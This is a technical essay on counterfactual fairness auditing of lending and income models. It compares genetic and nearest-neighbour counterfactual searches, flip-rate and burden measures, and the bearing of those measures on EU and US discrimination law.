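For FairC on Adult, the two searches produce gaps of similar size in opposite directions. Under genetic search, 64% of men's counterfactuals and 25% of women's flipped, a gap of 38.7 points. Under nearest-neighbour search, 25% of men's and 62% of women's flipped, a gap of 36.3 points the other way. The two results are therefore 75 points apart, but they look close if the gaps are reported without signs.

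Other results in the paper help to explain this. It reports each model's accuracy, precision and recall, and the sizes of three standard fairness gaps, but again not their signs. Only one combination of signs fits all of FairC's numbers. Those signs mean that FairC accepted about 75% of the women with a high income but only 51% of the men with a high income. It still accepted men more often overall, by about 5 points, because many more men in the data have a high income. About three-quarters of the people it accepted were men.

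Each search therefore agrees with one of two common ways of judging the model. Genetic search finds that men do worse, as does the comparison of people with high incomes, while nearest-neighbour search finds that women do worse, as do the overall acceptance rates. This match does not hold for every model. The model trained with adversarial debiasing also favoured high-income women, by about 72% to 58%, but genetic search found a small gap against women.

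The searches probably disagree because nearest-neighbour search replaces all of an applicant's feature values with those of a retrieved record, including values for features the model doesn't use. In the loan example, the model uses only income. Suppose that the only approved record is (51, 10) and that the sensitive-feature classifier assigns anyone with more than five years' tenure to group A. Genetic search gives applicant b the profile (50, 2), which stays in group B. Nearest-neighbour search gives b the record (51, 10), which flips to group A. Applicant a's counterfactual doesn't flip in either search, so the gap is 0 with genetic search and 100 points with nearest-neighbour search.

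If the model rewarded long tenure, genetic search would often have to raise b's tenure too, and the two searches would give more similar results. This fits the pattern on the full Adult data, which include household relationship, a feature whose values "husband" and "wife" strongly indicate a person's sex. An ordinary model can use this feature, but debiasing should reduce its influence. After debiasing, genetic search can leave the feature unchanged, while nearest-neighbour search still returns many husbands. Cornacchia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

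One study gives some evidence that the two searches can disagree. *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) measured how far counterfactuals were from the original people for LightGBM and adversarial debiasing on the reduced Adult data. With genetic search, the debiased model required smaller changes than LightGBM. Nearest-neighbour search missed this difference and found the same changes for both models, which the team attributes to the search using the same records each time.

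### Giving more weight to the closest counterfactuals

If the searches disagreed only about distant counterfactuals, a measure that favoured the closest ones would bring them together. Cornacchia and colleagues define such a measure in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*. They call it normalised discounted cumulative counterfactual fairness, or nDCCF:

nDCCF(x) = (sum of 1 / log₂(p + 1) over the counterfactuals that stay in x's group) / (sum of 1 / log₂(p + 1) over all k counterfactuals)

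p is a counterfactual's position in the list, counting from 1 at the top. The score is 1 if no counterfactual flips and 0 if all do, so it runs in the opposite direction to the flip rate. With three counterfactuals, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If only one flips, the flip rate is one third whichever it is, but nDCCF is 1.13 / 2.13 = 0.53 if it is the first and 1.63 / 2.13 = 0.77 if it is the third.

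On Adult, the difference in nDCCF between the groups follows the same pattern as the flip-rate gap. The nDCCF difference for XGBoost is 0.67 with genetic search and 0.77 with nearest-neighbour search, and for adversarial debiasing it is 0.07 and 0.49. The similarity is unsurprising because the nDCCF weights fall slowly. The top ten of 100 counterfactuals have 22% of the total weight, compared with 10% in the flip rate.

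Using fewer counterfactuals has a larger effect. The table gives the flip-rate gaps on Adult from the same paper, again in points:

| Audited model | Genetic: 10, 50 and 100 counterfactuals | Nearest-neighbour: 10, 50 and 100 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 54.8, 67.5, 70.4 | 74.9, 77.7, 78.4 |
| LFERM | 0.3, 18.8, 32.5 | 51.1, 65.5, 68.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.1, 4.2, 8.1 | 26.8, 48.1, 53.9 |

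For XGBoost, the searches are 20 points apart with ten counterfactuals and 8 points apart with 100. Part of their agreement therefore depends on generating many counterfactuals, which moves both results towards the general mix of accepted people. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that gaps are stable from about 20 counterfactuals per person, with LFERM as an exception. With ten counterfactuals, LFERM would appear almost perfectly fair under genetic search but would show a gap of 51 points under nearest-neighbour search.

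The order of the counterfactuals also matters. Re-ranking each person's counterfactuals to put the smallest changes in the model's score first raised LFERM's nDCCF difference over the top ten from 0.0007 to 0.54 under genetic search, and from 0.47 to 0.72 under nearest-neighbour search. So LFERM's apparent fairness under genetic search came largely from how DiCE orders the profiles, and the two searches give closer results when the ranking favours profiles that the model only just accepts.

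### Do invented profiles confirm what real ones show?

Cornacchia and colleagues regard the two searches as complementary. In their view, nearest-neighbour search finds real, similar people for whom a favourable decision coincides with membership of the privileged group, and genetic search then explores profiles outside the data and confirms the discrimination.

The first part describes the results for ordinary models on Adult reasonably well. XGBoost's gap is already 75 points when each person has ten neighbours, so it does not depend on distant records. But these neighbours don't show that the model treated anyone differently because of a proxy, as the loan example with a single approved record demonstrates.

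The second part requires genetic search to provide separate evidence, and it may not. In the related study on reduced Adult and German Credit, Cornacchia and colleagues started the genetic search from the nearest-neighbour results and used DiCE's defaults for nearly all other settings. They probably did the same in the larger comparison, so agreement between the two searches is weak confirmation. Disagreement is more informative because it arises despite the shared starting point.

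The related study also found that the searches changed different features. For both LightGBM and adversarial debiasing on reduced Adult, genetic search mainly raised capital gains. Nearest-neighbour search barely changed them and instead altered occupation, weekly hours and education. In the larger comparison, longer hours and more education were among the changes most strongly associated with a flip from female to male. This difference in features could explain why adversarial debiasing has a gap of 86 points under nearest-neighbour search and 33 under genetic search. It can't be the whole explanation, because LightGBM's counterfactuals differed in the same way and its gaps were almost equal, at 59 and 56.

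The nearest-neighbour counterfactuals were the closest to the original people, the random ones were the furthest, and the genetic ones were in between. This is odd because a genetic search that starts from the nearest records and minimises distance should end up at least as close. However, the study measured distance as a proportional change in each feature, while the search used a different measure. Most people in Adult have little or no capital gain, so any increase is a very large proportional change.

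### When the classifier or the sample decides the result

A flip rate depends on the sensitive-feature classifier as well as on the search. The gaps above were all measured with an XGBoost classifier predicting sex. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* also gives results for two other classifiers. On the full Adult data, the choice of classifier makes little difference for the ordinary models. On reduced Adult, it can matter more than the choice of search. The table shows the size of each gap in points, with genetic search first and nearest-neighbour search second.

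| Audited model, reduced Adult | XGBoost classifier | Neural network classifier | Random forest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.0 and 8.4 | 82.4 and 72.7 | 85.7 and 84.2 |
| Support vector machine | 18.3 and 11.7 | 86.2 and 54.7 | 66.7 and 77.2 |
| LFERM | 39.7 and 60.6 | 51.7 and 70.0 | 54.4 and 70.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 33.2 and 85.8 | 56.4 and 96.9 | 69.9 and 97.5 |

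The disagreement over logistic regression almost disappears with the random forest classifier. The disagreements over LFERM and adversarial debiasing remain with all three classifiers, so they are better evidence of a real difference between the searches.

The three classifiers have similar overall accuracy, between 74% and 75%, but their errors differ. Their published precision and recall imply that XGBoost correctly classifies about 61% of women, the neural network 50% and the random forest 44%. The random forest labels 78% of profiles as men's, although men make up 68% of the data. A classifier that labels too many profiles as men's will produce more flips among women's counterfactuals and fewer among men's, whichever search generated them.

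The nearest-neighbour results on reduced Adult also differ between two papers by Cornacchia and colleagues. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* reports gaps of 25.1 points for logistic regression and 65.6 for adversarial debiasing, while the larger comparison reports 8.4 and 85.8. For logistic regression, the direction of the gap changes too. The genetic results never differ by more than 9 points between the papers, though one would expect them to vary more, since only genetic search depends on chance. The accuracy figures for the audited models and the classifier are identical in both papers, so the models were probably the same. A different reference pool or version of DiCE could explain the change, but neither paper mentions one.

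German Credit is too small to show much. Its test set contains 100 people, 31 of them women, and the flip rate includes only those whom the model rejects and the classifier assigns to the correct group. The published precision and recall imply that the support vector machine rejected 16 people and LFERM rejected four. Some of the women's flip rates are such round numbers (30% with ten counterfactuals, 70% with 50) that they may describe a single woman.

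For the neural network and LFERM, no women remained. The papers then enter a flip rate of 0 for women, so the reported gap is just the men's flip rate. The neural network's gaps under the two searches, 29.1 and 29.0 points, nearly match only because the men's rates were similar. The same convention produces an extreme disparity in nDCCF, where a score of 0 means that every counterfactual flipped. When the neural network is used as the sensitive-feature classifier, it labels everyone in the test set as a man, and the reported gap is exactly zero for all ten models under both searches. An audit should report such cases as missing.

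The direction of the gap between men and women also varies with the search on this dataset. For logistic regression, XGBoost and FairC, men's counterfactuals flipped more often than women's under genetic search but less often under nearest-neighbour search. With so few people, these reversals could easily be due to chance.

### Burden gaps on credit data

Cavus and Yardimci compared the distances to counterfactuals instead of the groups the counterfactuals belonged to. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each of five datasets: German Credit, Taiwanese credit cards, Adult, and two more on consumer credit, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. They generated counterfactuals with What-If's nearest-neighbour search, NICE and MOC's genetic search. For MOC, they used the profile in the final set with the smallest Gower distance from the person.

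They sampled up to 50 rejected people from each group, which gave 3,357 counterfactuals in total. All of them were valid, so neither group lost people because a search failed. German Credit again provided few cases, with 14 rejected people in the disadvantaged group and 22 in the other.

The groups differed on three measures: distance, the number of changed features, and "minimality" (how far the counterfactual's score lies beyond the acceptance threshold). MOC's gaps in distance and changed features were close to zero on all five datasets, while What-If's were significantly larger. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that evolutionary search is the most equitable of the three approaches.

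The statistical support is weaker than the reported p-values indicate. The researchers used Friedman tests, which rank the three searches within each case and check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.0136 for distance, 0.0039 for minimality and 0.074 for changed features. With three searches and the five datasets as the cases, the test statistic cannot exceed 10, but the reported value for minimality is 11.09, so the test must have used more cases, most likely the 15 combinations of dataset and model. Three models trained on the same records are not independent cases, so the true p-values are probably higher.

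The measure also favours searches that return small distances. It records a gap of 0 whenever the advantaged group has the longer distances, so a search that treated that group far worse would still look perfectly equitable. This matters for HELOC, where the disadvantaged group is people with less than 15 years of credit history. By the paper's own figures, logistic regression accepted them 1.78 times as often as people with longer histories. Lenders usually consider a long history safer, so the outcome may have been coded in reverse. Either way, the measure is a poor check on this dataset because it detects gaps in only one direction.

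The cut-off at zero also turns random variation into apparent unfairness. Suppose the true gap is zero and the measured difference varies around it with a standard error of σ. Half of the time the difference is negative and is recorded as 0, so the average recorded gap is about 0.4σ. With 50 people per group, σ is one fifth of the standard deviation of individual distances. A search whose distances vary twice as much will therefore produce twice the gap on average, even if it treats both groups alike. Retrieved records tend to lie further away than invented profiles, and their distances probably vary more too.

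A related problem would remain without the cut-off, because an absolute gap shrinks when all distances shrink. Imagine these average distances for two groups:

| Search | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

Genetic search has the smaller gap, but it measures the disadvantaged group as having to travel 50% further than the other group, compared with 20% further under nearest-neighbour search. Cavus and Yardimci report gaps without each group's average distance, so their paper doesn't show which search has the smaller ratio. Their published code and data should make the ratio straightforward to calculate.

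The gaps are also small in practical terms. Across the models without bias reduction, the average distance gap was 0.0076. In a dataset with 23 features, changing one categorical feature adds about 0.043 to the Gower distance, nearly six times as much.

Even if MOC's gaps were smaller by every measure, "most equitable" would be ambiguous. A lender that sends counterfactuals to rejected applicants has a reason to prefer a search whose counterfactuals require similar effort from both groups, if the advice is realistic. MOC's near-zero gaps depend partly on choosing the closest profile from its final set. In the loan example, choosing the most plausible profile instead changed the gap from 0 to 7.

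An auditor instead wants to measure the model accurately. If a search reports almost no gap, the boundary may be equally close to both groups, or the search may be finding profiles so close to everyone that any absolute gap must be small. A larger gap from What-If may reflect sparse records rather than the model, as Cavus and Yardimci suspect, but they did not vary the number of records to test this. They could remove accepted records from the advantaged group until both groups had equally dense data, then check whether What-If's gap disappeared.

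In this experiment, the choice of search had a clearer effect on the measured gaps than the choice of model. The differences between logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting were not significant on any measure. The result for distance was close to significant (p = 0.058), so it is weak evidence that the type of model doesn't matter.

Cavus and Yardimci also tested three ways of reducing bias by reweighting or resampling the training data. Reweighting raised the average distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and one kind of resampling raised it to 0.0125. These averages combine all three searches, so they could hide a case in which bias reduction appeared to help under MOC but do harm under What-If. This matters because Cornacchia and colleagues found the largest disagreements on debiased models. Separate results for each search would show whether the two teams' findings agree.

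## What does a gap between groups show about discrimination?

Even when both searches find that women fare worse than men, the model may not be discriminating. In the example of Anna, whose approved profiles looked like a man's, Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that the change of predicted sex shows a biased decision. In their abstract, they say only that such a change could be a warning sign. The weaker claim is safer, because flip rates and burden can both differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how the model treats anyone.

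### Flip rates from random draws

When a search returns every accepted record, the flip-rate gap depends only on who is in the pool. Picking each applicant's counterfactuals at random from the accepted people gives the same gap on average. If a share q of those people are men, and the sensitive-feature classifier makes no mistakes, women's counterfactuals flip at rate q and men's at rate 1 − q, so:

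gap = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The Adult data show how large this gap can be. Men make up 67.5% of the dataset, and 24.8% of all people in it have a high income, with the rate 19.9 points higher for men than for women. These figures imply that about 31.3% of men and 11.4% of women have a high income, so men are 85% of the high earners (0.675 × 0.313 / 0.248) and women are 15%. Random draws from the high earners would produce a gap of about 70 points. Nearest-neighbour search found gaps of 76 to 79 points for the ordinary models.

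Even if the model accepted men and women at the same rate, random draws from the accepted people would give a gap of 35 points, because men are 67.5% of the data and would be 67.5% of those accepted. The gap would be zero only if the model accepted women at about 2.1 times the rate for men. Yet Cornacchia and colleagues define a fair model as one with equal flip rates for both groups.

An auditor can remove the effect of group size by weighting the records so that men and women count equally. With random draws, the gap then equals the difference between the two acceptance rates divided by their sum, which can be calculated without counterfactuals. For the high-income rates in Adult, the gap is 47 points.

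These estimates use people's true incomes, but the searches use the model's decisions. The published precision, recall and gap in acceptance rates allow a closer estimate for each model. For example, XGBoost accepted about 0.248 × 0.671 / 0.774 = 21.5% of people, and about 87% of those accepted were men. The table compares the gaps from random draws with the measured gaps on the full Adult data, in percentage points. A positive gap means that women's counterfactuals flipped more often.

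| Audited model | Men among accepted people | Gap from random draws | Nearest-neighbour gap | Genetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87% | 73 | 78 | 70 |
| Random forest | 87% | 73 | 77 | 73 |
| Logistic regression | 85% | 70 | 76 | 67 |
| LFERM | 84% | 68 | 68 | 32 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80% | 60 | 54 | 8 |
| FairC | 74% | 48 | 36 | −39 |

The nearest-neighbour gaps follow the same order as the gaps from random draws and never differ from them by more than 12 points. An auditor could have roughly predicted the nearest-neighbour gaps from the acceptance rates. LFERM accepted high-income men and high-income women at rates within 2 points of each other, but its nearest-neighbour gap was still 68 points.

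Genetic search also gives results close to those from random draws for the ordinary models, but not for the three debiased models. Its results for the debiased models therefore contain information that the acceptance rates do not. This fits the earlier explanation that only retrieved records bring along features the model doesn't use.

The Crime data show the same pattern as Adult. About 89% of the communities that XGBoost accepted were in the "white" group, so random draws would give a gap of 78 points. The measured gaps were 77 points with nearest-neighbour search and 79 with genetic search.

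Nearest neighbours should resemble the applicant, including in traits associated with sex, so counterfactuals for both groups should flip sex less often than random draws would. For XGBoost on Adult, men's flip rate was 8% instead of the expected 13%, but women's was barely lower than expected, at 86% instead of 87%. Even with only ten neighbours per person, 82% of women's counterfactuals flipped.

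So the share of women among the accepted people nearest to rejected women was hardly higher than among accepted people in general. This may be because few accepted women resemble the rejected ones, or because the distance gave little weight to the features on which men and women differ. The apparent fault in DiCE's category columns would cause the second problem. Neither explanation involves the model giving weight to a proxy for sex.

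### Errors in assigning counterfactuals to groups

When a counterfactual is a real record, the auditor may be able to look up the person's group. Cornacchia and colleagues used a classifier to predict the group for both searches, but a lender that records its customers' sex could look it up for nearest-neighbour search. A lender that is not allowed to ask for race would need the classifier for both.

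An invented profile has no true group. At best, the classifier can estimate what share of real people with such a profile are men, and for a profile like the separated husband there may be no such people.

The classifiers were about 85% accurate on Adult and 95% on Crime. On German Credit, XGBoost reached only 69%, no better than labelling everyone a man, since men make up 69% of the data. Its published precision and recall imply that it correctly classified 52 of the 69 men and 17 of the 31 women in the test set.

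Classification errors change the gap that random draws would produce, because q must now be the share of accepted people whom the classifier labels as men:

labelled share = q × (share of men labelled as men) + (1 − q) × (share of women labelled as men)

About 71% of the people with good credit in the German data are men, so the labelled share is 0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.45 = 0.67, and the gap is 33 points. Eight of the ten audits had rejected women whose flips could be measured, and in seven of those eight the nearest-neighbour gap was between 28 and 38 points. The samples are tiny, but random draws and a weak classifier could explain all of these results.

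The classifiers' errors affected the results on the full Adult data less than would be expected from their error rates. The XGBoost classifier was right for about 81% of men and 92% of women, and the random forest for about 88% and 81%. If these errors were equally common among accepted people, random draws would give a gap of 40 points with XGBoost and 55 with the random forest. But the measured nearest-neighbour gaps for ordinary models differed by less than half a point between the two classifiers.

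The mistakes must therefore be rare among the accepted records, or affect mostly the same people. This is plausible because the data list many high-earning men as husbands. In the reduced version of the data, which has no column for household relationship, the gaps depend heavily on the classifier.

Counting flips can exaggerate a difference between groups even when the classifier is as accurate as possible. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile are men. The most accurate label for that profile is "man", so every woman given the profile as a counterfactual counts as a flip and no man does, which makes the gap 100 points. Using the actual sex of people with that profile, 60% of the women and 40% of the men would count as flips, a gap of 20 points.

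Something like this may have happened with adversarial debiasing on the reduced Adult data. About 83% of the people it accepted were men, so random draws from them would give a gap of 66 points. With the random forest classifier, the nearest-neighbour gap was 97.5 points. Those neighbours were real people, so checking their sex in the dataset would show how much of the gap came from the classifier.

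Averaging the predicted probabilities would lose less information than counting labels. A change in the predicted probability of being a man from 49% to 51% counts as a flip, but a much larger change from 5% to 45% does not. To find proxies, Cornacchia and colleagues already calculate how strongly the change in each feature correlates with the change in this probability. On the reduced Adult data, moving into craft or repair work was associated with a higher probability, and moving into clerical work with a lower one. These correlations are useful for finding proxies, but they reflect both what the sensitive-feature classifier learned about men's and women's jobs and what the audited model rewards.

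### Three reasons for a longer distance

Burden avoids these problems because the auditor only needs to know each rejected applicant's group. However, a longer average distance has several possible causes, even when the search finds everyone's closest counterfactual.

A gap may arise because the groups' features are distributed differently. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups whose incomes have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. The model approves anyone with an above-average income and rejects the rest, and in the example these decisions are always correct. It approves half of each group. Rejected members are on average 0.8 below the threshold in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second, so the second group has twice the burden under the same rule.

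The model contributes directly to the gap if its boundary is less favourable to one group, as in the loan model that requires an income of 53 instead of 50 from people with a short tenure. An auditor can separate this cause from the first by comparing applicants with the same income rather than group averages.

The third cause of a gap is the distance measure. Suppose rejected women typically need two more years in their job to be approved, and rejected men need 5,000 more in income. If the distance adds tenure in years to income in thousands, the burden is 2 for women and 5 for men. If it counts tenure in months instead, the burden for women becomes 24, and women rather than men have the larger burden.

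Scaling each feature by how hard it is to change helps only partly. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) allows a scaling factor for each feature, but uses the same factors for everyone. Even if a year of tenure counts more than a thousand in income, it counts the same for someone in insecure work as for someone in a secure job.

The method that generates the explanations can itself introduce differences. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rejected applicants with similar finances. One applicant's counterfactual raises the salary by 10,000, while the other's adds a co-signer and improves the credit score. The paper treats this discrepancy as bias, but it could come from the model, from small differences between the applicants, or from how the search chose between two almost equally close profiles.

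### When is an unequal burden unfair?

Researchers disagree about whether a group's longer distance is unfair when the model applies the same rule to everyone. Gupta and colleagues value recourse in its own right because it gives people some control over decisions about them. They treat it as separate from non-discrimination and argue that a system should not offer real recourse to one group and only token recourse to another. For example, one applicant for a business loan might be told to double their net worth, while an applicant from another group need only take a cheap course in money management.

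One objection to equalising distances is that a lender has good reason to treat people far below the threshold as less creditworthy, and that equalising would lower the standard for them. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard was right, when it may reflect structural disadvantage. Their reply is strongest when the model's threshold has little connection with repayment, and weaker in the example with two income spreads, where the model makes no mistakes.

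Von Kügelgen and colleagues still consider that example unfair, because people in one group have to work harder for the same result. But they argue that distance is a poor measure of the work involved, since changing one feature can change others. Suppose a model approves anyone whose income and savings add up to 60, and two applicants each have an income of 40 and savings of 10. Both are 10 short, so they are the same distance from approval. If the first saves a quarter of any extra income, an increase of 8 is enough, because savings rise by 2. The second spends any extra income on rent, so approval takes more effort, an increase of the full 10.

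They also show that equal group averages can hide extreme unfairness towards individuals, so they propose comparing a person's cost of recourse with what it would have been in the other group, according to a causal model. For example, suppose everyone has a score of 0 or 1, the model accepts a score of 1, and an unobserved factor u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group A the score equals u, and in group B it equals 1 − u. Half of each group is accepted and every rejected person is 1 away from acceptance, yet each person would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

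In simulations, equalising the average distance across groups did little to reduce individual differences. On one artificial dataset, training a model with the method of Gupta and colleagues reduced the gap in average distance from 0.96 to 0.04, but the largest individual difference fell only from 1.63 to 1.36, and accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 68.1%.

*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, by Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), likewise measures the minimum effort needed to reverse a decision, for one person or on average for a group. It adds limits on which changes are feasible and accounts for the relative effort of different actions. This addresses some of the objections to using distance, but an auditor needs data on relative effort, which a lender's file rarely contains.

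A different argument starts from why people are in different positions. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) imagine two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a gifted programme. Anne is just below the cut-off and Dawn is far below it, probably because of their families' circumstances. Both improve their scores substantially. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn still hasn't got in after three more. On this view, Dawn's greater distance from the cut-off is unfair because it comes from circumstances she didn't choose, and the programme should reward her effort relative to that of people in similar circumstances.

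Bell and colleagues also point out that a distance measured on the day of rejection can be out of date when the applicant returns. In their simulation, only a fixed number of people can succeed in each round, so the cut-off may rise as others improve. They add up each successful applicant's effort over all attempts and compare the averages between groups. A person who starts 5 points short might need 7 in total if the cut-off rises by 2 while they improve, but a burden calculated only at the first rejection would be 5.

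This argument suits a programme with limited places better than it suits lending. If Dawn were applying for a loan she was unlikely to repay, approving it to reward her effort could leave her worse off. Bell and colleagues accept that a difference in distance may be appropriate in some settings.

Barrainkua and colleagues narrow the question to people who were qualified but rejected. The model is wrong about these people, so there is no need to debate whether they deserved to be further away. Barrainkua and colleagues use a measure called social burden:

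social burden(g) = average distance for group g's qualified but rejected members × share of its qualified members who are rejected

This requires a reliable label for who is qualified. Lenders usually know whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants they turned away would have.

The same paper gives a reason not to judge a model by the gap alone. On the Adult dataset, with groups defined by race, an ordinary neural network had a gap in social burden of only 0.03, and its worst-off group had a burden of 4.56. Retraining the network to give more weight to qualified people with long distances increased the gap to 0.85 but reduced the burden for every group, with the worst-off group's falling to 3.01.

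Conversely, making a classifier's decisions more equal can increase social burden. Barrainkua and colleagues adjusted the same network so that it accepted qualified members of each group at the same rate. With one of the counterfactual generators they tested, the worst-off group's social burden rose from 6.25 to 11.20, and the gap between groups grew from 0.16 to 3.06.

### Correlation with sex and treatment because of sex

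A more basic objection to both measures is that a flip shows only that an accepted profile is more typical of men, not that the model rejected the applicant because she is a woman. In the loan example with one approved record, nearest-neighbour search gave a gap of 100 points even though the model used only income.

An auditor can use genetic search to answer part of this objection. Changing one feature at a time and checking whether the decision changes directly tests each feature's effect on the model's output. But the outputs can't show why men and women have different values of a feature.

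Suppose a lender's female applicants mostly work part-time, its male applicants mostly work full-time, and its model favours applicants who work long hours. Women may work fewer hours because they do more unpaid care. Or sex may have no effect on hours, but the lender advertised to part-time women and full-time men. Either explanation could produce the same records, model and flip rates. But a rejected woman would probably have worked longer hours if she had been a man only under the first explanation.

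*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* generalises this point, arguing that observational data alone can't show whether a model's explanations are fair between groups, because the answer depends on causal assumptions. It concludes that methods which explain a model from the outside can't certify that its reasoning is fair. Both searches are such methods, and generating more counterfactuals doesn't remove the limitation.

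The usual reply is that a model can discriminate without using sex and without its developer intending any harm. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work that defines discrimination as a causal influence of the protected attribute on the decision, whether direct or through other features. If care duties reduce women's hours and the model penalises short hours, sex influences the decision through hours, and this proxy can be enough to make the model discriminatory under that definition.

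This reply justifies the audit only if the influence is real, so it still needs the causal assumptions. It also doesn't establish which influences are acceptable. Women's income may be lower because of past discrimination by employers and still be a good predictor of whether they can repay a loan. Excluding every feature that sex influences would settle the matter, but it can make predictions less accurate. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, this approach made recourse equal for individuals but reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 65.5%. The guarantee of equal recourse also assumes that both groups can take the same actions with the same effort.

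An audit can uncover an injustice without showing that the lender caused it. Changes outside the model, such as subsidies for the disadvantaged group, may sometimes be a better remedy than changing the model.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

The causal dispute roughly parallels the legal distinction between unequal treatment and neutral rules with unequal effects. Flip rate and burden can each be relevant to some of the questions a court would ask, though neither is a legal test.

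EU directives prohibit race discrimination (2000/43/EC) and sex discrimination (2004/113/EC) in access to goods and services, including credit. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

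Using a proxy can be either direct or indirect discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company mounted meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but at an ordinary height elsewhere. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company's reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination.

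A model that penalised the value "wife" in a household-relationship column could raise a question of direct discrimination, because that value nearly always identifies a woman. Weekly hours are a much looser proxy for sex, so a claim about them would more naturally be one of indirect discrimination. A high flip rate doesn't show which case applies, so the auditor has to identify the feature that changed the decision and check how closely it corresponds to group membership.

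The range of protected attributes in lending has also widened. The EU's directive on age discrimination (2000/78/EC) covers only employment. The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, prohibits discrimination in the conditions for obtaining consumer credit on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These grounds include age and disability as well as sex and ethnic origin. The directive still permits different conditions when objective criteria justify them.

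### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US lending

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately. A lender can defend a policy with a disparate impact by showing a business need for it, but may still lose if a less harmful alternative would serve that need.

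The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age, marital status and several other attributes. Whether it covers disparate impact is contested. In 2015, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, but it has not decided the question for the credit act. Regulation B, which implements the credit act, long allowed for such claims. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B while keeping the ban on intentionally using proxies.

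The legal value of an audit depends on the type of loan and on the version of Regulation B in force when the lender made the decision. If disparate-impact claims are unavailable, a flip-rate gap would have to support a claim that the lender deliberately used a proxy, but a search that examines only the model's decisions provides no evidence of intent. For mortgages, the 2015 ruling requires a claimant to identify a policy that caused the disparity, so a gap is not enough by itself.

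In both legal systems, a claim about a neutral rule ordinarily starts with a difference in outcomes, such as acceptance rates. A flip rate that random draws could have produced adds little to that comparison. Counterfactuals are more useful for the next step, finding the criterion responsible for the difference. If genetic search repeatedly gets women approved by changing only their weekly hours, the auditor has a specific rule to investigate.

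Burden might help a claimant when women and men have equal approval rates but rejected women are much further from approval than rejected men. The claimant could argue that this greater distance is a disadvantage in itself, although courts are less familiar with it than with a difference in approval rates. The lender could answer that the rejected women had lower incomes.

The lender's justification then depends on whether weekly hours predict repayment, and whether another feature would predict it equally well with less harm to women. Neither search can determine this, because both examine what the model accepts without examining who repays.

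## Can either search test whether the protected attribute itself changes the decision?

To measure burden or flip rate, an auditor starts with a rejected person and searches for profiles that the model would accept. A complaint of discrimination, however, usually concerns whether the model would have made the same decision about this person in another group. To test this, an auditor keeps the person's merits fixed, changes the group and compares the decisions. Researchers have adapted both genetic and nearest-neighbour search for this test. The resulting versions differ in what they hold fixed, and some work only if the model takes the protected attribute as an input.

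### Switching the attribute in the model's input

If the model receives the attribute, the auditor can change its value, leave everything else alone and run the model again. Suppose the loan model required an income of 50 from group A and 52 from group B. It would approve the member of group A who earns 51, but reject the same record with the group changed to B. Only the group differs, so this one pair proves that the model's decisions depend on it.

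Genetic fairness testing searches for pairs of invented profiles that differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions. The search can score each candidate profile by how much the model's output changes when the attribute is switched, then recombine and mutate the best ones. Fan and colleagues (2022) designed a genetic search for such pairs that uses an explanation method to choose starting profiles for which the protected attribute matters a lot.

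This kind of search is good at finding a fault but can't measure how common it is. In the example, any income from 50 up to 52 produces a pair, whatever the tenure, so a search could generate thousands of pairs. If 40 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have incomes in that range, the rule affects 40 people, however many pairs the search finds. The auditor can count the people affected by switching the attribute for every real applicant, which requires no search.

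CERTIFAI's test for individuals compares distances instead of decisions. Sharma and colleagues took 100 people from the Adult data whom their model rejected and ran the genetic search twice for each, once with race or gender fixed and once with it free to change. If acceptance is easier when the attribute can change, they argue, the person could claim that the model is unfair to them. They published fitness scores for three people, which convert to these distances:

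| Person | Attribute | Distance with the attribute fixed | Distance with the attribute free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Gender | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Race | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Three people are too few to show how often the model used race or gender. For each of them, a search that always found the closest counterfactual would show whether it did, because changing an input that the model ignores never shortens the distance. A genetic search can find a closer counterfactual by luck, so the auditor should repeat both runs.

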